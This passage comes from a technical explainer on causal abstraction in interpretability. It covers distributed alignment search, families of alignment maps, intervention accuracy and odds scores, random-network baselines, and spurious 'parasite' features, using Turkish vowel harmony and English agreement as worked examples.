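5. Multiply by the inverse of *R* to return to the network's own coordinates.
6. Put the result in place of the base's hidden state and run the remaining layers.
7. Compare the output with the causal model's prediction, *g*(*b*, *f*(*s*)), using cross-entropy. For a single predicted output, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives it.
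8. Adjust *R* by gradient descent to lower the cross-entropy, and repeat with other pairs. The network and the causal model stay as they are.
9. Fix *R* and score it on pairs that played no part in the training.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to one formula. Let *P* keep the first *k* coordinates and set the others to zero, and let *I* leave everything unchanged. The new hidden state is then

*h*′ = *R*⁻¹ [ (*I* − *P*) *R* *h*(*b*) + *P* *R* *h*(*s*) ]

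and training looks for the *R* that minimises

*L*(*R*) = − Σ log *p*( *g*(*b*, *f*(*s*)) | *b*, *s*, *R* )

where the sum runs over the training pairs and *p* is the network's probability after the swap.

If the feature occupies a single coordinate, the swap has a simpler form, which Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) use in *CausalGym*, a set of 29 English tasks on which they compare DAS with other methods:

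*h*′ = *h*(*b*) + ( *a*·*h*(*s*) − *a*·*h*(*b*) ) *a*

Here *a* is the first row of *R*, a vector of length 1. In the two-neuron example *a* is (0.71, 0.71), the difference in brackets is −5.66, and the swap adds (−4, −4) to (3, 1), which again gives (−1, −3).

Gradient descent in this example would rotate *a* until the endings are correct. For *pul* and *ip*, any *a* at an angle between about 32° and 77° to the *h*₁ axis produces *-ün*, so one pair is not enough to determine the exact direction. Other pairs narrow the range, especially those whose base is only slightly rounded or slightly unrounded, because a small error in the angle then changes the ending. The search can also stop at a poor solution. Geiger and colleagues ran it three times from different random starting points and reported the best run.

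If the causal model has several intermediate variables, each gets its own block of coordinates, and each block can come from a different source. The remaining coordinates always come from the base. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses this version to study how language models keep using the correct pronoun.

DAS leaves the network unchanged, but it can have many parameters with which to fit its training data, so the score on held-out pairs matters. A full matrix for a state of 4,096 numbers has 16.8 million adjustable entries. Learning only the *k* rows that define the feature requires far fewer, about 1,000 for a two-dimensional feature in a state of 512 numbers. Arora and colleagues train on 400 examples per task and test on 100 others, whereas Geiger and colleagues report scores on training data in their main results tables and held-out scores in an appendix.

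For the Turkish plural, it is better to hold out whole stems, including some with final letters that the training stems lack, than to hold out pairs. Holding out pairs is a weak safeguard if the same stems appear in the training and held-out sets. With a hundred stems, for example, a random tenth of the ordered pairs will contain almost no stems that are new to the map.

### Four families of alignment map

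An alignment map is an invertible function that re-expresses the hidden state. An orthogonal matrix is one kind. Other kinds allow more or less freedom, and choosing one means assuming something about how the network encodes features. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) connects three of the four families below with well-known hypotheses about encoding.

| Alignment map | What the experimenter can swap | Assumption about the network |
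|---|---|---|
| Identity | chosen neurons | Each feature has neurons of its own (the privileged bases hypothesis) |
| Rotation | coordinates along any perpendicular axes | Features lie along straight directions (the linear representation hypothesis) |
| Invertible linear map | coordinates along axes at any angle and scale | Features lie along straight directions, which need not be perpendicular |
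| Reversible non-linear network | coordinates along curves | Features may lie on curved surfaces (the non-linear representation hypothesis) |

The identity map leaves the state unchanged, but the experimenter still has to select the neurons. Sutter and colleagues add them one at a time, each time choosing the neuron that lowers the loss most.

With a rotation, the experimenter can also use combinations of neurons, such as *u*. Strictly, the usual software allows any orthogonal matrix, which may include a reflection as well as a rotation. The change from (*h*₁, *h*₂) to (*u*, *w*) includes a reflection, but reversing the sign of *w* would make it a pure rotation without changing the results of the swaps.

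An invertible linear map *M* adds a freedom that is easy to miss. When the feature occupies one coordinate, the swap becomes

*h*′ = *h*(*b*) + ( *r*·*h*(*s*) − *r*·*h*(*b*) ) *c*

where *r* is the first row of *M* and *c* is the first column of its inverse. With a rotation, *r* and *c* are the same vector, so the swap changes the state along the direction in which it measures the feature. With a general linear map they can differ, as long as *r*·*c* = 1.

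For example, let *M* turn (*h*₁, *h*₂) into (*h*₁, *h*₂ − *h*₁). Then *r* is (1, 0) and *c* is (1, 1), so the swap measures only *h*₁ but changes both neurons equally. Swapping backness from *ip* into *pul* gives (−3, −5), with *u* = −5.66 and *w* = 1.41. The ending is *-ün*, as predicted, although *h*₁ depends on rounding as well as backness. The mistake shows up when the source is *kız* (girl), which is back and unrounded, with the state (1, 3). Because *pul* is also back, swapping backness from *kız* into *pul* should change nothing, but this map moves *u* to 0, exactly between front and back.

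In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues use a family between these two. Each member rotates the whole state, then applies an arbitrary invertible linear map to only the first few coordinates (two in their experiments).

A non-linear map is necessary if no direction corresponds to the feature. Suppose that front stems lie close to the origin and back stems lie in a ring around it. Any line through the origin has front stems in the middle and back stems at both ends, so no direction runs from front to back. Distance from the origin would separate them, but it is not a linear function of the neuron activations.

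Sutter, Minder and colleagues use a reversible residual network for such cases. A typical layer of this kind splits the vector into halves *x*₁ and *x*₂ and computes

*y*₁ = *x*₁ + *F*(*x*₂)

*y*₂ = *x*₂ + *G*(*y*₁)

where *F* and *G* can be any small networks. Subtracting *G*(*y*₁) from *y*₂ recovers *x*₂, and subtracting *F*(*x*₂) from *y*₁ then recovers *x*₁, so the map is invertible however complicated *F* and *G* are. More or wider layers give it more freedom.

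Geiger and colleagues expected non-linear maps to be hard to find, and rarely necessary because networks connect their layers linearly. If a rotation fails, the network may still encode the feature non-linearly. Success with a very flexible map can also be uninformative, because under fairly weak assumptions an unrestricted map can match *any* network to *any* causal model. Researchers therefore need to report each score with the family of maps that produced it.

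### Interchange intervention accuracy and the odds score

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output is the one that the causal model predicts:

IIA = (number of pairs on which the network outputs *g*(*b*, *f*(*s*))) / (number of pairs tested)

Suppose a Turkish test has 200 held-out pairs. The suffix should change on 100, and the network gives the predicted suffix on 82 of those. The suffix should stay the same on the other 100, and it does on 96. The IIA is (82 + 96) / 200 = 0.89. It is better to report the two rates separately as well. Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* that IIA becomes ordinary accuracy if every base is its own source, because such a swap changes nothing.

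IIA works less well when many continuations are correct. After "The author near the senators", a language model can reasonably continue with *is*, *was*, *has* or *who*, and its most probable word may have nothing to do with number. Arora and colleagues therefore choose two words in advance, one that fits the base and one that fits the source, and measure how far the swap shifts the balance between them:

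odds score = log [ *p*(base word) / *p*(source word) × *p*′(source word) / *p*′(base word) ]

Here *p* is the probability before the swap and *p*′ the probability after it. A score of 0 means the swap did not change the balance between the two words.

Suppose the source is "The authors near the senators", so the words are *is* and *are*. Before the swap, the model gives *is* a probability of 0.40 and *are* 0.02, a ratio of 20 to 1 in favor of *is*. After the swap, it gives *is* 0.05 and *are* 0.30, a ratio of 6 to 1 in favor of *are*. The odds score is log(20 × 6) = log 120 ≈ 4.79, using natural logarithms.

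A positive score does not guarantee that the preference has reversed. If *is* fell only to 0.20 and *are* rose only to 0.10, the score would be log(20 × 0.5) = 2.30, yet the model would still prefer *is*. For this sentence, *are* becomes more probable than *is* only when the score exceeds log 20, or about 3.0. The threshold depends on how strongly the model originally preferred the base word, so an average odds score can't be converted into a success rate.

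The scale also has no upper limit. For a model with a billion parameters, Arora and colleagues report an average of 10.74 for DAS and 0.03 for a random direction. They take the best token position at each layer and average over layers and tasks. With natural logarithms, 10.74 corresponds to shifting the balance by a factor of about 46,000. This clearly shows that the swap has an effect, but not whether the network normally uses the direction in this way.

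### Chance level and ceiling

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.70 may be impressive or worthless, depending on how many of the test pairs should leave the output unchanged. Even intervening on a location that has no effect on the output succeeds on all of those pairs.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, estimated the chance score by replacing the learned matrix with a random rotation. They studied Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, which had to answer "Yes" if a price lay between two bounds and "No" otherwise. Random rotations scored about 0.50 for a causal model that checks each bound separately and about 0.60 for one that treats the whole interval as a single variable. The scores differ because the causal models differ in how often the swap should change the answer, so each needs its own baseline.

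The ceiling is usually close to the network's accuracy without any swap. Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly, while the causal models were always right, so even a perfectly located variable would often lead to a mismatch where Alpaca makes mistakes. At one location the causal model with two bounds scored 0.83, and a random rotation scored 0.53. Placing the result between chance and ceiling gives

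(0.83 − 0.53) / (0.85 − 0.53) = 0.94

For the single-interval model, the best score of 0.72 rescales to (0.72 − 0.60) / (0.85 − 0.60) = 0.48. The two raw scores differ by 0.11, but the rescaled scores suggest that the single-interval model accounts for about half the behaviour it could, while the other hypothesis accounts for nearly all.

A causal model can score above the ceiling set by the network's accuracy. One that checked only the lower bound reached 0.90, higher than Alpaca's own accuracy, and Wu and colleagues explain that a swap can sometimes put the network in a better state than it was in before. A causal model can also exceed the ceiling by predicting the network's errors. If a network produces *saatlar* as the plural of *saat* (hour), a rule that treats *saat* as a back-vowel word will match that output, but a rule based on correct Turkish won't.

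Wu and colleagues also ran the test on only the inputs that Alpaca got wrong, and the two-bound model still scored 0.71. They compare this with a task accuracy of 0 and suggest that the network uses the same mechanism when it errs. But zero is too low a baseline. There are only two answers, so a swap with no effect can count as a success, as when Alpaca wrongly says "No" and the causal model predicts that the swap will change "Yes" to "No". The pattern of scores across layers and positions is more persuasive evidence, because it was much the same as in the main experiment, with a correlation of 0.84.

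### Layer, position and number of coordinates

A score belongs to one layer, one position and one value of *k*, and a change in any of them can turn a success into a failure. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their causal model has one intermediate variable for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does. With 16 neurons per layer, DAS gave these IIA scores, where chance is 0.50:

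| Coordinates per variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

For comparison, a search over blocks of neighbouring neurons reached only 0.60 in layer 1, and the assignment of neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. Scores are low in layers 2 and 3 probably because the network has by then begun to combine the two comparisons into its answer, so a rotation can no longer separate them.

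In a transformer, the score depends on the token position as well as the layer. Wu and colleagues found high scores for Alpaca near the end of the price, low scores over the next four tokens, and high scores again at the last token before the answer. They infer that the model computes the comparison at the earlier position and later copies it to the last one. As a control, they tested the token just before the price, where a left-to-right model cannot yet have made the comparison. The corresponding control for a Turkish plural is a token before the stem.

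Late locations carry the opposite risk, because the state may already contain the answer. To check for this, Wu and colleagues fitted the map on instructions that asked for "Yes" or "No" and tested it on ones that asked for "True" or "False". The map transferred well except in the top layers at the last position, where the choice of answer word had apparently merged with the comparison. One could check a map for backness the same way, by fitting it on the plural and testing it on the genitive.

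More coordinates usually give a higher score, but they also make it easier to swap something other than the feature. At *k* = *d*, the swap replaces the whole hidden state. Geiger and colleagues found a subtler problem in a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With 256 of the 768 coordinates in layer 9, a variable for "the word in the first sentence entails the word in the second" reached an IIA of 1.00. They then fitted another rotation inside those 256 coordinates and found that half of them encoded the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 0.98. The 256 coordinates therefore stored the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. In the network that compares pairs, the same check stayed at chance, so the matching variable did not break down into the individual objects.

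The simplest way to choose *k* is to train a separate map for each value and compare the results, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) does. Wu and colleagues replace this search with Boundless DAS, which learns the number of coordinates together with the rotation. Each coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it comes from the source. Training gradually sharpens the boundary between coordinates taken from the source and those left unchanged, and every weight is set to exactly 0 or 1 for the final test. In successful runs on Alpaca, each variable needed 5–10% of the state, or roughly 200 to 400 of its 4,096 coordinates.

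Finding the layer and position still requires repeated fitting. *PLOT* (2026) tries to reduce this work by first matching the effects of interventions across many locations. The best of several hundred scores will look good partly by luck, so the experimenter should choose the location on one set of pairs and report the score on another.

### Which kind of abstraction DAS tests

Causal abstraction has several formal definitions, which differ in how the variables may correspond to the network and in which interventions have to agree.

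**Constructive abstraction** assigns each variable of the causal model its own group of neurons. The groups cannot overlap, and some neurons may belong to none. For each group, a function translates the activations into a value of the variable. The relation holds if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the causal model. The two-neuron network does not satisfy this relation for backness and rounding because both neurons contribute to both features.

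**Distributed abstraction** uses an invertible map to re-express each layer's hidden state in new coordinates, then applies the same condition to groups of those coordinates. Each coordinate can contribute to only one variable, even when a neuron contributes to several. The two-neuron network therefore passes, with *u* representing backness and *w* representing rounding.

**Input-restricted abstraction** is the weaker version that allows only values from real inputs, possibly after other such swaps. For example, the experimenter may replace the value of *u* for *pul* with its value for *ip*, but may not set *u* to 1,000 if no word produces that value.

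DAS tests for an input-restricted distributed abstraction whose map belongs to the chosen family. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this an input-restricted linear abstraction when the maps are rotations. The exact relation requires agreement on every pair, so an IIA below 1 supports only an approximate version, and a perfect score on a sample doesn't establish agreement on the untested pairs.

The definition includes a function that translates the feature's coordinates into a value such as "back", but DAS never constructs one for the intermediate variable. It compares only outputs, and experimenters take a low loss as sufficient evidence that a suitable function exists. A high loss is harder to interpret because the search may have missed a map that exists. Wu and colleagues therefore warn that failing to find a causal structure with their method does not prove that the network lacks it.

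## How much freedom the alignment map may have

The intervention test is worthless if the alignment map is too flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove, under five fairly weak assumptions, that if the map may be any invertible function, every causal model that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. No hypothesis could fail such a test, so passing it would give no information about the network.

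### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

A deliberately silly causal rule for the Turkish plural illustrates the problem. Let *f* be whether the stem has an odd or even number of letters. Let *g* attach the correct suffix if the value of *f* matches the stem's real letter count, and the wrong suffix otherwise. Without an intervention, the value always matches, so the rule gives the right plural for every noun. Its output differs from the backness rule's only when someone replaces the value of *f* with one from another stem.

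Now take a network that writes correct plurals, and a map that re-expresses its hidden state as two coordinates. An unrestricted map can number the stems and write each stem's number in both coordinates: (1, 1) for *ev*, (2, 2) for *at* and so on. To swap the feature, the experimenter replaces the first coordinate. With *ev* as the base, the two rules then make these predictions:

| Source | *ev* after the swap | Backness rule | Letter-count rule |
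|---|---|---|---|
| *at* (2, 2) | (2, 1) | *evlar* | *evler* |
| *pul* (3, 3) | (3, 1) | *evlar* | *evlar* |
| *ip* (4, 4) | (4, 1) | *evler* | *evler* |
| *yüz* (5, 5) | (5, 1) | *evler* | *evlar* |

No real stem has coordinates like (2, 1), so whoever builds the map can choose which hidden state this point stands for. They can make the backness rule pass by choosing a state from which the network outputs *-lar*, or make the letter-count rule pass by choosing one from which it outputs *-ler*. Repeating this for every pair gives either rule a perfect score on the same network.

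The general proof works through the network layer by layer in much the same way. Each hidden state that a real input can produce gets coordinates, any one of which identifies the state. Swapping coordinates between two different states therefore creates a combination that no real input has. The base and source can still be identified from this combination, so it determines what the causal model predicts, and the map sends it to a hidden state with that output. The map must remain invertible, so each combination needs its own hidden state. There are enough states because a small enough change to a hidden state doesn't change the network's highest-scoring output, so infinitely many states lead to each output, more than there are swaps.

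With a rotation, we cannot choose the state after the swap separately for each pair of original states, because one fixed formula determines it from those two states.

The theorem needs these assumptions:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Strings of text qualify, and so do digital images.
2. No two inputs have the same hidden state at any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove this for transformers with random weights, with probability 1 and ignoring rounding errors. The proof covers the states at all token positions taken together. They only conjecture it for a single position.
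3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that makes the network prefer it outright, without a tie. Language models can violate this in theory, though it seems to hold in practice.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the causal model its own coordinate, in the right order, and still have one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task. When nobody swaps anything, the map has no effect on the output, so it cannot correct the network's mistakes.

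For text models, none of these is likely to protect an experimenter. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes causal abstraction as a necessary condition for a valid interpretation and says other theoretical frameworks should complement it. With an unrestricted map, the condition excludes no causal model that solves the task, so only those other frameworks can rule any of these models out.

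### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

The theorem leaves open whether anyone could find such a map by gradient descent. To test this, Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment in which a small network decides whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. Their network had three layers of 16 neurons and was right on more than 99% of inputs. (The inputs are real-valued vectors, which are not countable, so the theorem does not formally cover this case.)

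One of the three causal models tested computes both comparisons as separate variables, another computes only the left-hand comparison separately, and the third copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in a single step. When the alignment map was a rotation, the two comparison models scored far lower in the third layer than in the first, as in the original experiment. When the map was a ten-layer reversible network, both scored close to 100% in every layer. The difference between layers, which had looked like evidence about where the network stores the comparisons, therefore depended on the choice of map.

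They then fitted maps to an untrained network with random weights. The most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% for the model with both comparisons, on held-out data in the first layer, where guessing would give about 50%. Such a network violates the fifth assumption, but this lowers the map's IIA only slightly when nearly every trial involves a swap, because the map helps to determine the output after a swap.

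The copying model stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem suggests that a suitable map exists. Follow-up experiments suggest that the maps lacked capacity. A map trained on 1.28 million interventions did not exceed 55% even on its training data, while one trained on only 1,000 exceeded 99% on its own. The arrangement of the network's states also made the task hard for a smooth map. In the first layer, the closest states with the same comparison results were about 20 times closer together than the closest states with different results. The states still encoded the identity of the first object, but only in tiny differences. A trainable map is therefore never quite unrestricted, and its failure can partly reflect how the network arranges its states.

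The other main experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, which have published training checkpoints. The task was indirect object identification. A text introduces Juana and Kristi, then continues with "Kristi gave it to", and the language model should supply "Juana". The causal model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. It predicts the second name introduced for ABAB and the first for ABBA.

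Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but a non-linear map aligned the causal model perfectly with randomly initialised networks of all sizes. The two smaller models also aligned with the causal model after training, though less well than at random initialisation. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the hidden states of small models end up pointing in similar directions, which makes the information harder for the map to use.

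Training the map was erratic. For the random 31-million-parameter network, the loss stayed level between roughly 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then fell suddenly. Someone who stopped after 5,000 steps would have reported that no alignment existed. In a replication with five separately trained versions of the largest model, one version learned the task, but even a flexible map failed to align with it. The researchers attribute this failure to poor training of the map.

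### The map gets simpler as the network learns

As training progressed, less flexible maps could reach high scores. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000. A map with eight reversible layers scored close to 100% from the random initial weights onward. A four-layer map scored nearly as high, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and a rotation came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. The small network that compares pairs showed the same trend.

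Comparing maps over the course of training is more informative than any single score. At the beginning, the map had to compute most of the distinction between ABAB and ABBA. By the end, a rotation was nearly enough, which suggests that the network had come to compute the distinction itself. The rotation's score also rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task, while the eight-layer map would have given the same result before and after the model learned anything.

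Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them to think the network encodes the variable linearly, but that they cannot justify this formally. They also note that the rotation sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

### New sentences and new names

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues liken the map in their proof to an extreme form of overfitting. The numbered stems above are an example, because the map assigns a hidden state to each pair of stems individually and so does not determine what should happen to a stem that was not on the list.

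But held-out data did not reveal that the maps were too flexible in their main experiments. In the Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but used names that had also occurred in training, and the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model was indistinguishable from the fully trained one. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, the random model no longer aligned, even with a flexible map. The trained model still aligned perfectly with a non-linear map and reasonably well with a rotation.

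For a Turkish test, holding out whole stems may not be enough. If the model takes individual letters as input, a flexible map could learn which four vowels go with *-lar*, even in a random network, and apply that to new stems. A harder test would fit the map on stems with *a, ı, e* and *i*, then evaluate it on stems with *o, u, ö* and *ü*. The map could transfer if the network represents back vowels as a class, but it should not transfer in a random network, where the vectors for *a* and *o* are unrelated.

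Generalisation also has a limit that has nothing to do with memory. In a further experiment, Sutter and colleagues built networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to decide whether

(*p* and *q*) or (*q* and *r*)

is true, where *p*, *q* and *r* are comparisons between random vectors. One causal model computes the two bracketed parts and joins them. Another uses the equivalent formula *q* and (*p* or *r*), and so has different intermediate variables. The researchers trained one network to use the bracketed parts and another to use the alternative, then fitted maps for both causal models to each.

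| Network trained to use | Rotation, right causal model | Rotation, wrong causal model | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| the two bracketed parts | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | high for both |
| *q* and (*p* or *r*) | about 1.00 | about 0.65 | about 1.00 for both |

These are IIA scores in the second layer, where training had placed the variables. The test inputs were freshly drawn random vectors, so the non-linear map cannot have memorised them. It had apparently learned to compute the wrong model's variables from information in the hidden state, and this worked just as well on new inputs. Testing on unseen words can therefore detect a map that memorises, but not one that has learned a general way to compute the variables itself.

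### Linearity, penalties and random networks

That experiment is also the best evidence for restricting maps to rotations, since the rotation identified the right causal model both times. But the case was favourable because the researchers had trained each network to hold its variables in designated neurons, where a rotation can hardly miss them. It remains unclear how well rotations would separate the two models in a network that had learned its own encoding.

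Some features seem to be curved. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A rotation can still move a whole circle if the feature is given both coordinates of the plane in which the circle lies, but everything else in that plane moves with it. Interventions with rotations also assume the linearity that they would be testing. Requiring linearity reduces the problem of false positives but doesn't remove it, because rotations can produce them too.

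Another option is to allow non-linear maps and penalize complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, where a powerful classifier may learn a property by itself instead of finding it in the hidden state. Besides selectivity (the control with random labels), they tried plotting accuracy against the probe's complexity and scoring probes by minimum description length, which measures how much information is needed to transmit the labels using the probe. None of these settled the question. For alignment maps, nobody has a principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. If a rotation scores 0.90 and a one-layer non-linear map scores 1.00, the definition of causal abstraction doesn't determine which result to believe.

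Even the ranking of maps by complexity depends on how complexity is measured. For a hidden state of 1,024 numbers, a full rotation has 523,776 free parameters, while one reversible layer, in which *F* and *G* each have a single hidden layer of 64 units, has only about 131,000 weights. The non-linear map is therefore simpler by parameter count. An experimenter who penalises complexity needs to state the measure used, and it would be better to report the whole curve of scores from simple to flexible maps than a single penalised score.

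A baseline on a random network avoids the exchange rate. The experimenter takes the same architecture, draws new random weights, and fits a map of the same family with the same pairs, number of coordinates and amount of training. This baseline shows how much fitting can achieve by itself, whereas the random rotation that Wu and colleagues used on Alpaca estimates the score of an unfitted map. Sutter and colleagues point out that earlier studies, including the original work on DAS, had found scores above chance on random networks.

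This baseline would have been decisive in the Pythia experiment. The trained 410-million-parameter model and the random one both get perfect scores, which makes the trained model's score less impressive. With new names, only the trained model aligns.

A large gap between the trained and random networks shows only that training produced something the map can use, which may not be the hypothesised variable. A trained network also contains partial answers and correlated features that a random one lacks. A random network does not always score lowest, either. The small Pythia models scored lower after training than before, and the four-layer map did worse at step 1,000 than at the start. A checkpoint from just before the network learned the task would be a sensible additional baseline, since that network has already learned word frequencies and other general statistics.

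### Using linguistics to restrict the map

In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris propose using linguistics to restrict the alignment map. They argue that almost unconstrained maps make interpretability results hard to reproduce or generalise, and often impossible to falsify. Phonology, morphology and syntax already offer structured hypotheses about what a language user computes, so researchers could limit their search to those.

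One proposal is that researchers restrict alignment maps to subspaces consistent with descriptive linguistic rules, and treat linguistic generalisations as hypotheses about the network's internal causal structure. They would evaluate each causal claim with interventions and tests of necessity and sufficiency, and measure how localised the representation is.

In one of two Turkish examples that illustrate the tests, *n* becomes [ŋ], the sound in English *sing*, before *g*, so /sen+ge/ surfaces as [seŋge], while /sen+de/ stays [sende]. Switching off the feature for this assimilation (a lesion) should give [senge], which would show that the feature is necessary for the change. Switching it on (stimulation) should give [seŋde], which would show that it is sufficient. Turkish spelling writes both sounds as *n*, so a text model's output could not show either effect. The example needs a model that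 works with phonemes or speech, and Salhan and Voudouris include such models in their programme.

The other example is *kitapta* ("in the book"), where the feature is vowel harmony. They expect neither a lesion nor stimulation to change the output, and look for a change in an internal variable. This is a weak test, because the stem is already back and even a location with no influence on the suffix would match the prediction. A front stem would be more useful, because if stimulating backness turned *evde* ("in the house") into *evda*, the output itself would be evidence.

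More seriously, most of these requirements don't restrict a non-linear map. The map in the theorem passes every interchange intervention by construction, so it would pass a sufficiency test that inserts values from real words. The theorem covers only such values, so it doesn't apply to lesions, but a flexible map could also learn to send lesioned states to the required outputs. Localisation doesn't help either. The proof gives each variable a single coordinate, so a map that explains nothing can still localise a feature perfectly. Localisation is informative only when the map is also restricted, as when a rotation finds the feature in 2 of 1,024 coordinates.

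The remaining option is to restrict the map to subspaces consistent with descriptive rules. A descriptive rule such as "the plural is *-lar* after a back vowel" is about words. It fixes *f* and *g*, and it would exclude the letter-count rule before any experiment began, but it does not limit which directions in a hidden state the map may use. If the map were unrestricted, the backness rule would pass even on a network that actually counted letters. Sensible hypotheses are more often true, so choosing one makes a false discovery less likely, but the test itself would add no evidence.

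A description can restrict the map only if it implies something about how hidden states relate to each other, and a few descriptions plausibly do. In Turkish, the plural, the genitive and many other suffixes depend on the same backness value, so one map should work for all of them. Any two back stems should be interchangeable as sources for the plural. Rounding and backness vary independently in Turkish stems, so swapping one should not change the other. Each of these requirements excludes many maps that would fit the plural by itself.

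These generalizations also stop being neutral between theories once they are built into the map. Linguists of all schools agree that the suffixes follow the same pattern, but not that speakers use one shared variable to produce it. A linguist who explains the pattern through stored forms and similarity could expect the network to handle the plural and the genitive separately, and a typical back stem to have a stronger effect than an unusual one. A map that the experimenter forces to serve both suffixes, or to treat all back stems alike, would hide those differences. Salhan and Voudouris commit themselves further when they describe the aim as finding "hidden symbolic rules (or rule orderings)", because an ordering of rules exists only in a rule-based account.

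The experimenter can avoid this commitment by leaving the same generalisations out of the fitting and using them as tests. They would fit a rotation on the plural and try it on the genitive, then check whether rounding stays unchanged and whether some back stems work better than others as sources. A map that merely memorised the plural should fail on the genitive, but a map that found a real feature specific to the plural might fail there too, so a failure would not show which explanation is right. Both explanations would remain open, however, whereas constraining the map in advance would have excluded the second before the experiment started.

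## Spurious features and the checks that expose them

An unrestricted alignment map can fit every causal model, and requiring the map to be linear prevents this. However, a feature can still pass the intervention test spuriously. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe one such case, which they call a parasite feature. One direction in the hidden state separates the inputs by some property, and moving the state along another direction changes the output. The network does not connect the two directions, but an alignment map can. The swap then takes the property from the first direction and moves the state along the second, so the output changes as the causal model predicts.

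Their thought experiment starts with an English language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Someone adds a neuron with no outgoing connections, whose value is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The enlarged model behaves like the original on every sentence, so gender cannot determine its verb forms. Yet there is a map under which swapping the subject's gender changes *is* to *are*.

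### A parasite in two dimensions

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first records the subject's gender, which does not affect the verb the model produces. The verb is singular if the second number is negative and plural if it is positive. "The man" has the state (−1, −0.2) and "the woman" has (1, −0.2), so both take *is*. We then test the deliberately false hypothesis that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

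Now suppose the map rotates the axes by 45 degrees, so that the supposed feature occupies the coordinate (*h*₁ + *h*₂) / √2. Its value is −0.85 for "the man" and 0.57 for "the woman". Swapping the feminine value into the state for "the man" adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or (1, 1), which changes the state from (−1, −0.2) to (0, 0.8). The verb is now plural, as the false rule predicts.

| Base | Source | State after the swap | Network's verb | Verb under the false rule |
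|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | (0, 0.8) | *are* | *are* |
| woman | man | (0, −1.2) | *is* | *is* |
| man | man | (−1, −0.2) | *is* | *is* |
| woman | woman | (1, −0.2) | *is* | *are* |

Only the last row reveals the rule. Swapping feminine into feminine changes nothing, so the network still produces *is* where the rule requires *are*. An experimenter who tested only contrasting pairs would report 100% success. Separate rates for the two kinds of pair would be 100% where the rule's output should change and 50% where it should not.

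This protection works only because the rule is also wrong about ordinary sentences. Researchers normally propose causal models that match the network's behavior without intervention. With such a model, swapping between inputs that have the same feature value leaves a correct output correct, and a parasitic feature can pass the test on every kind of pair.

### When a linear map can join two directions

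Let *p* be a unit vector that separates the inputs and *q* a unit vector that steers the output. Sutter and colleagues give conditions under which an invertible linear map can always connect the two.

- For every state, *p*·*h* is above δ if the feature value is 1 and below −δ if it is 0.
- The network gives the output for value 1 whenever *q*·*h* is above τ, and the output for value 0 whenever *q*·*h* is below −τ.
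- The two directions do not lie on the same line, and gap / spread > (max + τ) / 2δ.

In the inequality, *max* is the largest value of |*q*·*h*| in any natural state, and *gap* is the smallest difference between |*q*·*h*| and τ. *Spread* is the widest range of *p*·*h* among states with the same feature value.

The two-dimensional case meets these conditions easily. With δ = 0.9, τ = 0.1, and subjects of the same gender varying by 0.1 along the first axis, the gap is 0.1 and the maximum is 0.2. The left side of the inequality is therefore 1, and the right side is 0.3 / 1.8 = 0.17.

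The proof constructs the map. The swap measures the state along *p* and, if *p* and *q* are perpendicular, changes it along *p* + λ*q*. λ must be large enough to move a state across the output boundary when the feature values differ, but small enough to keep it on the same side when they match. The inequality guarantees that such a λ exists. In the example, λ can be anything between 0.17 and 1, and λ = 0.5 takes "the man" to (1, 0.8), which is plural.

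These conditions don't depend on whether the network uses the property measured along *p* to choose its output. The theorem also requires the causal model to agree with the network when nobody intervenes, which its conditions leave out. This agreement is needed because, for inputs with the same feature value, the proof shows only that intervening leaves the output unchanged. The gender rule doesn't meet this requirement.

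A rotation has to measure and change the state along the same direction, so it cannot amplify a small difference. If the two genders were at −0.1 and 0.1 on the first axis, the 45-degree swap would move "the man" only from −0.2 to −0.1 on the second axis, and the verb would stay singular. A linear map with λ = 5 would move "the man" to 0.8.

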